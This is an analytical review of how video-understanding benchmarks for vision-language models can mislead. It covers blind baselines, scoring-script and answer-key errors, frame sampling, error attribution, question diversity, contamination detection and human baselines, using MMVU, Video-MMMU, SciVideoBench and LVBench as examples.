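A model with enough subject knowledge could answer most of MMWorld's questions without the videos. Any test that covers professional subjects has this problem. Answering a question about an operation or a chemical reaction may depend on what the model knows, what it sees, or both, and an accuracy score doesn't show which.

One clip in MMVU, a test of specialist subjects, shows someone blowing into a flask of limewater until it turns cloudy. The question supposes that 2.24 litres of gas take part in the reaction and asks how many grams of solid form. A mole of gas fills 22.4 litres under standard conditions, so this is 0.1 mole of carbon dioxide, which produces 0.1 mole of calcium carbonate, or 10 grams. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SciVideoBench*, cite the question as one that a model could answer without watching. They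 are mostly right. The text doesn't name the reaction, but a model could guess it because limewater is the textbook example of a gas forming a solid, and a single frame would confirm it. The calculation doesn't depend on how the events in the clip unfold.

### MMVU: experts write the questions and check them

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *MMVU*, took more care than most to write questions that depend on the video. Their 67 annotators, mostly students of the subjects concerned, picked concepts from a textbook that need movement to explain, such as a laboratory procedure or how a machine works, and then looked for a video of each. They left out the sound, avoided clips with much text on screen and excluded lectures. *MMVU* has 3,000 questions about 1,529 clips in 27 subjects.

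An expert then reviewed every question. Reviewers changed or sent back any question that contained a mistake or could be answered from the text or a single frame. They revised 523 questions and eventually dropped 72 of those. Because people judged whether the text was enough, a language model may still be able to answer some of the remaining questions from the text alone.

The human scores show how much the test depends on knowledge. Five people averaged 49.7% on 120 questions when they had the clips but no reference material. After reconsidering their answers with textbooks and the internet, they reached 86.8%. The clips were the same both times, so the 37-point rise came from the added knowledge and the extra time. Nobody answered with the reference material but without the clips, so the scores don't measure how much the video helps a well-informed person.

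OpenAI's o1 scored 77.0% on a sample of 200 questions, and GPT-4o scored 66.7% on the full test set. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 errors from four other runs of leading models. They attributed 27% to missing or misused knowledge in the reasoning, 18% to plain misperception and 20% to relying too much on the text. In another 20%, the model lacked the specialist knowledge to interpret what was on screen, such as when it saw a medical instrument but didn't recognise it. Knowledge therefore affects how much a model can learn from the same frames, and part of any gain from visual input on such a test depends on it.

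### Video-MMMU: before and after the lecture

*Video-MMMU* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can learn from a video. The researchers collected 300 videos of college-level lectures and worked solutions, averaging more than eight minutes, and wrote or selected three questions for each. A perception question asks for something the lecturer says or shows. A comprehension question often changes one number in a worked example, such as the launch angle of a projectile. An adaptation question poses a new problem that needs the same method.

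The model answers the adaptation questions twice, first without the lecture and then with it. The measure is:

knowledge gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

This is baseline-adjusted accuracy with the model's own earlier score as the baseline. Going from 90% to 95% gives a gain of 50%, because the model has fixed half of its errors, while going from 0% to 5% gives a gain of only 5%. Questions the model could already answer raise its earlier score but don't count towards the gain.

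The table shows selected results on the 300 adaptation questions. The first column follows from the published counts and rates.

| | Right before | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 122 | 72 | 13 | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o | 143 | 44 | 19 | 15.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 42 | 30 | 11.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 134 | 49 | 33 | 8.7% |
| InternVL2-8B | 111 | 46 | 61 | −8.5% |

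The models in the top rows started with higher scores than the students and improved less. Chance does not easily explain GPT-4o's improvement, but it could explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain is also about 8% when calculated from the counts in the table, not 11.4%. The students' gain may be slightly too high, because they had a second attempt at each problem and no comparison group made two attempts without a lecture.

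Hu and colleagues conclude from the last two columns that models struggle to keep their correct answers while learning from a video. That may be true of some models. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified a bar in a truss as diagonal, then watched a lecture on trusses, adopted its method and misidentified the same bar as vertical. For weaker models, luck is a simpler explanation. Most of the questions have many options, so a model that guessed correctly the first time will usually guess wrong the second time, whether or not it watched a video.

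A lecture on how much can flow through a network helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet stop counting the same capacity twice and correct its answer from 107 to 95. More often, the model recalled the method but couldn't adapt it to the new problem. This failure accounted for 64 of the 100 errors that annotators examined.

The before-and-after measure separates new knowledge from prior knowledge, but a model can learn from a lecture by reading the slides, which hold much of the content as words, formulas and diagrams. Deng and colleagues cite a system that reasons over language and reaches 82.7% on Video-MMMU. A large gain would therefore be evidence that a model can use the content of a video, but only weak evidence that it can follow movement.

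The gain also becomes harder to measure as models learn more. Hu and colleagues took the adaptation questions in science, engineering, medicine and business from MMMU and its harder successor, MMMU-Pro. Models could already answer about half of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the pictures.

### SciVideoBench: questions about a particular moment

Deng and colleagues put timestamps in their questions so that answering requires the video. Their 241 videos come from the *Journal of Visualized Experiments*, which publishes filmed laboratory methods alongside written papers. A question might be what would go wrong if the researcher skipped the step that starts at 02:31. Someone who knows the field could list the likely consequences of skipping different steps, but only the video shows which step is meant.

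Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions from the video, its transcript and the paper. Another stage replaced descriptions of events with references to times. Human experts checked that the video contained the evidence, and when the narrator mentioned a quantity that wasn't visible, such as a temperature, the experts added it to the frames as text. The 1,000 finished questions, each with ten options, consist of 385 hypothetical questions about mistakes, changes or the purpose of a control, 370 questions about concepts and 245 that require a calculation.

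Accuracy in per cent was as follows. All the models answered without written reasoning except in the fourth row.

| | Hypothetical | Conceptual | Calculation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o without the video | 20.0 | 14.1 | 11.8 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o with the video | 28.1 | 30.3 | 11.8 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4o with the video, reasoning step by step | 32.7 | 37.8 | 34.3 | 35.0 |
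| Graduate students | 18.7 | 18.1 | 14.3 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the video | 67.8 | 69.7 | 50.6 | 64.3 |

GPT-4o did no better on the calculations with the video than without it, because it couldn't do them without working through them step by step. Its blind score on those questions is therefore a poor guide to whether the text gives the answer away, though Deng and colleagues take the low blind score as evidence that the questions need the video. The blind model did best on the hypothetical questions, where general knowledge of what goes wrong in a laboratory is most useful.

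The students' score of 17.4% is similarly ambiguous. They answered without reference material, which lowered people's scores on MMVU by 37 points. Without an open-book score, it is hard to know how well an informed person would do or how many of the questions have a sound answer.

### The newest scores

Song and colleagues included all three tests in their audit, again with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 as the frontier models. As with MMWorld, some tests have two 32-frame scores, and the audit uses the first as its reference. All figures are percentages.

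| Test | Chance | No video | One frame | 32 frames, reference | 32 frames, other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MMMU | 11.6 | 56.2 | 59.2 | 70.5 | 80.6 |
| MMVU | 20.0 | 57.5 | 78.7 | 76.9 | 89.9 |
| SciVideoBench | 10.0 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 65.0 | |

The blind score on SciVideoBench has more than tripled since GPT-4o's 15.8%, although the questions still refer to moments that a blind model can't see. The answer options probably explain part of the rise. For the calculation questions, Deng and colleagues made the wrong answers by adding random noise to the right one, so the right answer tends to fall near the middle when the options are sorted by size. If each wrong answer is independently as likely to be too high as too low, always choosing the fifth smallest of the ten options is right 24.6% of the time (126/512), compared with 10% for random guessing. This strategy works on only a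 quarter of the questions, so it can't explain most of the rise.

A model might also recognise the experiment from the options and recall the published paper. Song and colleagues found none of the sampled questions word for word in the Dolma training text, but the papers themselves could still have been in training data. Newer models may simply be better at judging which of ten outcomes is plausible.

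On MMVU, one frame raised the score by about 21 points, and the other 31 frames added nothing in the reference run. The experts who checked for questions that a single frame could answer therefore seem to have missed many. The other run, with 32 frames, scored 11 points higher than the model with one frame, so the video may still help. By the audit's rule, MMVU breaks at the frame level.

Video-MMMU does better, failing only the checks in which the frames are shuffled or the model gets a tenth of the clip. This is a minor flaw for a lecture-based test, since slides make sense in almost any order. The 14-point visual gain in the table may be too low, because a summary table in the same audit gives 48% accuracy without the video, 44% with one frame and 70% with 32 frames. On 269 questions answered both with and without the frames, adding them corrected 78 answers and made 22 wrong, a net gain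 of 21 points.

Hu and colleagues' formula can also be applied to these figures, with the blind score as the "before" score. The reference runs with 32 frames then close about 33% of the gap between the blind score and a perfect score on Video-MMMU, 46% on MMVU and 24% on SciVideoBench. These values are rough, since different models may have produced the two scores. The video helped least on SciVideoBench, although its designers tried hardest to tie the questions to the video. Part of the reason may be that 32 frames of an eight-minute video are about 15 seconds apart and can miss the moment a question refers to.

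The highest scores match or exceed the human ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 83.6% on Video-MMMU in 2025, compared with 74.4% for the students, and the better MMVU run in the audit is above the open-book human score, though on different questions. Frontier models probably have the knowledge these tests require and can extract a good deal of information from a few frames. The scores don't show whether they can follow a procedure as it unfolds. When Song and colleagues classified the reference model's remaining errors, 25 of 30 on Video-MMMU and 35 of 44 on MMVU concerned knowledge or reasoning, and only one of the 74 concerned time.

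### Whether a knowledge test needs a blind control

Song and colleagues write that a benchmark that claims to measure knowledge "could exempt the text level" of their audit, although they apply it to every benchmark. There is a good case for the exemption, because a surgeon can answer some questions about an operation before the video starts, and a test of medical knowledge ought to reward the same ability in a model. Deleting every question that a model gets right without the video would remove the central facts of each subject and leave the obscure ones. The deletions would also never end, as the rising blind score on SciVideoBench shows.

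The objection is that a score earned without the video can't be evidence about watching it. If the designers wanted to measure only knowledge, written questions would take less work. But they describe these three as tests of understanding video, learning from it or reasoning about it, so an exemption for the knowledge part of that claim doesn't cover the rest.

The objection is a good reason to publish the blind score but a poor reason to delete the questions. Suppose two models score 77% with the video, but without it one scores 70% and the other 40%. The first has mostly shown knowledge, while the second has shown that it gets a lot from the clips. Neither result is a defect in the test, but a leaderboard that lists only the 77% hides the difference. Even if the text-only attack were dropped, MMVU would still fail the single-frame one.

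Even a published blind score does not show how a model answered the questions it gets right both with and without the video. Test designers could find out by using time references in pairs. They could ask what would happen if the researcher skipped the step at 02:31, then ask the same about the step at 05:10, with the same options but a different right answer. Knowledge of the field would help equally with both questions, so a model would need the video to match each answer to its question, as with the two filmings of the glass.

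SciVideoBench's calculation questions already come close to this separation, because the model supplies the formula and has to take every number from the video. But the experts added some of those numbers to the frames as text, so a model can read them from one well-chosen frame.

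## Scoring, sampling and labelling errors that move the result

A benchmark that blocks every shortcut can still produce a misleading score. The score also depends on which frames the model receives, how the evaluator extracts an answer from its reply, and whether the answer key is correct. Any of these can shift a score by more than the gap between two competing models.

### Reading an answer out of a reply

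QBench-Video, the test of picture quality, comes with a scoring program that accepts only a bare option letter. Piercy and colleagues gave Gemini 3.6 Flash the test's 868 multiple-choice questions without the videos, and the program scored the replies at 17.3%, less than half the 37.3% expected from guessing. The model had put the letter in parentheses in 562 replies, which the program counts as wrong. When a language model picked the letter out of each reply, the same replies scored 50.8%.

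The blind model beat guessing by 13 points in that run, but the released program would have led a researcher to conclude that the text of QBench-Video gives no clues to the answers. The program credited about 150 of the 306 replies without parentheses, or 49%, close to the 50.8% for the whole run. The format of a reply therefore had little to do with whether it was right.

The official scoring program for Video-MME can err in the other direction. According to *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026), it divides the number of correct answers by the number of readable replies, so unreadable replies are left out. If a model gave readable answers to 2,000 of the 2,700 questions and got 1,400 right, the program would report 70%, whereas counting unreadable replies as wrong would give 52%. The rule made no real difference in that study because nearly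 every reply was readable, but readers can tell this only because the study published the share of readable replies.

Open-ended answers need a judge, and the choice of judge can change which system scores higher. Piercy and colleagues had two language models mark the same answers to NExT-QA. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge accepted.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.4 mini as judge |
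|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, answering directly | 63.2 | 54.0 |
| Deep Video Discovery, a published agent | 58.6 | 48.0 |
| Piercy and colleagues' own agent | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| Active Video Perception, a published agent | 49.4 | 37.4 |

Direct answering leads by nearly five points with one judge and trails slightly with the other. Random variation doesn't explain this difference, because repeated scoring by the same judge usually changed a result by less than a tenth of a point. Neither judge is consistently stricter, since GPT-5.4 mini accepted more answers than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on EgoSchema.

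Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which allow any rating from 60 to 80 for a count that is off by one. Since 80 is enough to count as correct, a judge can accept or reject "six" for "seven" without breaking the rules. The study publishes results from both judges, which at least shows readers how much depends on the choice of judge. Option-Delayed Replay avoids using a judge by letting the agent pick an option at the end. A hand check, like the one on MMWorld's judge, gives an error rate.

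### Errors in the answer key

Piercy and colleagues had an outside firm answer all 1,549 LVBench questions again. The firm's 34 annotators wrote answers in their own words and marked the supporting footage before seeing the published answer key. They found 19 questions unanswerable, and the text of the correct answer changed for 313 (20.5%) of the other 1,530.

The firm changed about a fifth of the answers, but only 94 of the corrections, affecting about 6% of all the questions, moved the key to a different one of the original options. The other 219 reworded the correct option. Gemini 3.6 Flash matched the published key on 84.1% of the questions, more than the 79.5% whose answers stayed the same. It must therefore have matched that key on at least 70 of the questions whose answers later changed, and probably on many more. One of the plainer faults is in a question that asks what words appear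 on screen. Options A and D both read "RACE TO RESCUE", but only D counts as right.

With the corrected answer keys, Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from 84.1% to 84.9% and Piercy and colleagues' agent rose from 82.2% to 86.3%, which put the agent ahead. The researchers present the relabelling as a measure of the keys' accuracy, not as evidence about which system is better. That caution makes sense, since the agent is their own and it is unclear why it gained more.

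Correcting labels does not always change how models rank. *SAFIRE* (2026), a test on images of fire and smoke, found errors in 12.9% of 2,800 hand-checked questions. Models scored 1.3 to 5.4 points higher on the corrected subset than on the full benchmark, but their order hardly changed. The subset includes only some of the benchmark's questions, so the corrections may not account for the whole difference in scores.

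Song and colleagues traced only 5% of 6,863 model errors to faulty labels. This is a share of one model's errors, while the LVBench figure is a share of all questions. Song and colleagues also used language models as judges and gave them the published answer, which the judges may have tended to accept. The LVBench annotators chose their answers before they saw the key, which is the better procedure.

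### Too few frames or too few pixels

Suppose a model receives f frames per second, evenly spaced, and the decisive event lasts t seconds and could begin at any moment. The chance that at least one frame falls inside the event is:

P = min(1, f × t)

If a hand touches a glass for 0.3 seconds, a model that reads one frame per second has a 30% chance of receiving a frame of the contact. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions about brief events. In a sample of 300 clips, 87.7% of the 609 decisive events lasted a second or less. The best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 39.6%, and most open models scored below 25%.

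More frames helped some of those models, but missing frames explain only part of the errors. Reviewers looked at the sampled frames for a subset of questions, and models still made many errors where the reviewers judged the frames sufficient to answer.

Frame sampling is much sparser in long videos. The videos in *VideoOdyssey* (2026) average 109 minutes, so 64 frames are about 102 seconds apart and even 256 are 26 seconds apart. Using more frames raised Qwen3-VL-235B's score from 38.1% to 40.6% but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 45.6% to 44.3%. With gaps this long, sampling twice as many frames would probably still miss most brief events.

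On other benchmarks, accuracy depends heavily on the frame budget. Song and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 up to 600 frames on benchmarks whose videos average five minutes or more. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | 32 frames | 128 frames | 512 frames | 600 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeScope | 64 | 78 | 89 | 91 |
| LVBench | 57 | 64 | 74 | 75 |
| Video-MME | 81 | 83 | 85 | 85 |
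| Video-MMMU | 81 | 80 | 81 | 83 |
| FineBench | 63 | 63 | 56 | 56 |

The same model scores 57% or 75% on the same LVBench questions depending on how many video frames it is given, a number that many leaderboards don't report. Scores on 18 of the 30 benchmarks in this group rose by at least five points with more frames, and scores on nine were still rising at 600 frames.

The number of frames sampled from each video can also change which model ranks first. In *DataVista* (2026), a test on videos that present data in charts, GPT-5 scored highest with 8 or 16 frames, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 32 or 50. Going from 8 to 32 frames raised the average score of five models by 11.6 points on basic chart reading, but by only 2.1 points on the benchmark's highest level of question.

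Each frame takes up visual tokens, so sampling more frames within a fixed token budget means lowering their resolution. Halving a frame's width and height cuts its tokens to about a quarter. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) compares three ways to use about 5,760 tokens: 16 frames at full resolution, 64 at half the width and height, or 256 at a quarter. Many small frames worked best in general, but tasks that depend on fine detail did better with fewer, sharper ones.

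Song and colleagues tested sharper frames and denser frame sampling separately with Qwen3-VL-8B on 57 benchmarks. Scores on eleven benchmarks, including tests on slides and endoscopy, improved clearly more with sharper frames, and scores on three improved more with denser sampling. On the other 43, the two gains differed by less than five points.

Frame sampling can also change the scores VLMs give when they judge videos. *LabInstruct* (2026) uses VLMs to grade generated videos of laboratory procedures. GPT-5.6 Sol's average grade for the same videos rose from 22.6 at two frames per second to 35.2 at eight, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's average stayed between 34.5 and 36.3. Running a test at two frame budgets is an easy way to check for this effect, and a result that holds at only one of them is mostly due to sampling.

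### Failing to see and failing to reason

A model that misjudges an object's speed can reason correctly from that mistake and still give the wrong answer. *PerceptionComp* (2026) describes this pattern in Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. After they get one object or state wrong, the rest of their reasoning often stays coherent but leads away from the answer.

Its designers split each question into steps and look for the first step where the model's conclusion differs from an expert's. For the Gemini 3 models, 5% of failures began at step one, 20% at step two, 40% at step three and 25% at step four. Expert reviewers attributed 60% of the failures in the middle steps to spatial mistakes, such as misjudging where things are in three dimensions. This method separates the original mistake from its consequences, but it requires an expert solution for every question.

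Most error analyses sort whole answers into categories instead. *MMErroR* (2026) defines four: misreading the picture, misapplying outside knowledge, misunderstanding the question, and faulty inference. It gives models a chain of reasoning that contains exactly one error and tests whether they can name its category. Real answers can contain more than one. Deng and colleagues found wrong perception in 70.68% of the SciVideoBench errors they analysed, faulty reasoning in 63.25% and missing knowledge in 49.40%. These add up to 183%, so the average wrong answer had nearly two causes, and the figures don't show which came first.

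Song and colleagues took more precautions, giving two independent judges the same 32 frames, the question, the right answer and the model's wrong answer with its reasoning. They counted an attribution only if both judges agreed. The judges disagreed on about 12% of the MMWorld cases and 26% of the Video-MMMU cases. For a sample of 1,103 failures, the researchers also shifted the frame sampling times by half an interval and asked the question again. The answer flipped in 108 cases (9.8%), which they excluded as unstable.

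Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right. At least one of them, Claude Opus 5, is a VLM, and it has to infer the cause of an error from reasoning that may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The categories also overlap. Reliance on language priors was the most common category on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that resisted every shortcut and had detailed attributions. This label means that the model answered from expectation, either because it ignored the frames or because it could not make them out.

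Experiments that supply the visual information directly, such as the transcripts in VSTAT and the exact coordinates in DominoBench, are better evidence because they show whether a model still fails when it doesn't have to read the picture.

### How many different questions there are

Two hundred questions may contain far fewer different ones. Song and colleagues measure this with the Vendi score, a measure of diversity. For each pair of items, i and j, they multiply the similarity of the video frames by the similarity of the question texts. Identical items have a similarity of 1 and unrelated ones a similarity near 0. These products fill a table K with n rows and n columns, and the effective size is:

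n_eff = exp(−Σ λₖ ln λₖ)

Here λ₁ … λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, which sum to 1 and show how the items divide into groups of similar ones. Two hundred copies of one question have a single non-zero eigenvalue, so their effective size is 1. A hundred copies each of two unrelated questions have an effective size of 2, and 200 unrelated questions, which have 200 equal eigenvalues, have an effective size of 200.

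In the audit, a draw of 200 items had a median effective size of 32, and on 39 benchmarks it was 20 or less. An effective size of 32 can arise without any duplicates, for example if every pair of items has a similarity of 0.47, so it does not mean that 168 of the questions are redundant. Items on the same subject, such as clips of kitchens and the questions about them, resemble one another even when they are distinct.

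Near-duplicate questions make up at least half the items on 63 benchmarks. This count compares the wording of the questions, so "How many chairs are there?" counts as a repeat when asked about two different rooms, even though the model has to look at each room to answer. When Song and colleagues gave each cluster of near-duplicates less weight, accuracy moved by more than one point on 93 benchmarks. Questions also repeat between benchmarks. PAI-Bench-U and PhysicalAI share 191 questions, so a model's scores on the two are not independent.

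When a benchmark asks several questions about each video, its score is less certain than if every question had its own video. LVBench has 1,549 questions but only 103 videos, and a model that misreads one video may miss several questions about it. Piercy and colleagues therefore calculate their margins of error by resampling whole videos instead of single questions, a method simple enough to use with any benchmark.

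### Test questions in the training data

A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions and answers can recall them. Unlike the shortcuts in earlier sections, this contamination can affect even sound questions. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites a finding from the developers of Llama 2 that more than 16% of the samples in MMLU, a widely used text benchmark, were contaminated. The size of the effect is much harder to measure for video benchmarks because outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models.

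Developers can search their own training data for leaked test items, but they need a sensible definition of a match. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) counts a training example as leaked only if both its image and its text match a test item. The same photograph with a different question is legitimate training data. The search covers only paired image-text data, so it misses anything the language model memorised earlier.

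Outsiders have to look for indirect signs that a model was trained on test data, and some of the methods don't work well. Xu (2026) tried four in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, and two held up under control tests. One looks for close matches between test images and a large public collection of medical figures. The other checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a dataset's published order than to a shuffled one, as it might if it had been trained on the dataset in that order. Xu warns against relying on the remaining two on their own, which look for test items that are suspiciously easy for the model to predict.

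*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) trained open models on test items, so that it was known which models were contaminated, and then changed the meaning of the items. This consistently exposed the contaminated models, while earlier detection methods failed or gave mixed results. The original and changed items are close to a minimal pair, since a memorised answer is wrong once the item has changed. Continually replacing the questions, as MMBench-Live does, or generating new scenes from a simulator avoids contamination for a while.

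### Run settings and human scores

A model's score can also change with the tester's choice of reply limits (as in GRIP-V and InfiniteWorld), step-by-step reasoning and software tools. Tools alone added nearly 20 points for Claude Opus 5 on Video-Index. When two models are tested under different settings, the gap between their scores reflects the settings as well as the models.

Small differences in score remain even when a tester copies the settings. Piercy and colleagues reran two published agents with the original code and the same underlying models. Deep Video Discovery scored 73.7% on LVBench (74.2% published) and 73.8% on EgoSchema (76.6% published). Active Video Perception scored 76.3% on LVBench (74.8% published). A lead of two or three points between separate studies is therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

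Human scores depend on test conditions too. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers that introduced visual question benchmarks and found that 52 had no human score. Only one of the papers stated a time limit for people, and only one stated the screen resolution.

People answered 960 two-option questions about still images under controlled conditions. Those who saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right, and those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. On one benchmark the difference was 24 points. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first group and six beat the second. Whether a model is "better than people" can therefore depend on the viewing conditions, which most papers don't report.

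The best human scores in Kang and colleagues' study are still not an upper limit on what people can do. On V*, a test of small details in large pictures, people in the study scored at most 60.6%, compared with a published human score of 98.95%, because they saw the pictures at a fixed size and could not zoom in. Video adds further choices, such as whether people may pause or replay a clip. Kang and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same questions, options and scoring, and showing people the question first.

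Samples of people are often small as well. The volunteers on Video-Index scored 56%, 68%, 56% and 40% on the four groups of questions, all multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 questions per group. If that is right, the margin of error on their overall 55.0% is about 10 points. GPT-6 Astra's 79.3% would still be clearly higher, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's 54.7% would be indistinguishable from the human score. Video benchmarks could follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, and state how many people took part, how they were recruited, and what time and resources they were allowed.

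### Reading one reported score

Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 84.1% on LVBench in tests by Piercy and colleagues, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75% in an audit by Song and colleagues. Because these scores come from separate evaluations, the nine-point gap may not reflect a difference between the models.

| What to check | Gemini's 84.1% | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | All 1,549 | Claude answered a sample of 300, which adds a margin of about 5 points |
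| Frames | One per second, or half that for the longest videos | An hour gives up to 3,600 frames, and Claude had at most 600 |
| Sound | Supplied on some of the six benchmarks in the study | The audit supplied none |
| Format | Four options | Open-ended answers scored 63.8% or 56.0%, depending on the judge |
| Text alone | 40.4% without the video | Guessing gives 25%, so the text is worth 15 points |
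| Answer key | The published one | The corrected key adds 0.8 points here and 4 for one agent |
| Tools | None | The best agent in the same study scored 82.3% |
| Training data | Unknown | The questions have been public since 2024 |

The number of frames alone could explain the gap, since Claude gained 18 points between 32 and 600 frames. With 32 frames each, Claude Opus 5 scored 57% and Gemini 3.5 Flash, an earlier version of the Google model, scored 46%. The two headline figures don't show which model understands long videos better. Only a test of both models with the same questions, frames and scoring could show that.

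Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. For example, Gemini's scores with and without the video come from the same model, questions and scorer. Resampling whole videos gives a range of 41.3 to 46.2 points for the gain from adding the video.
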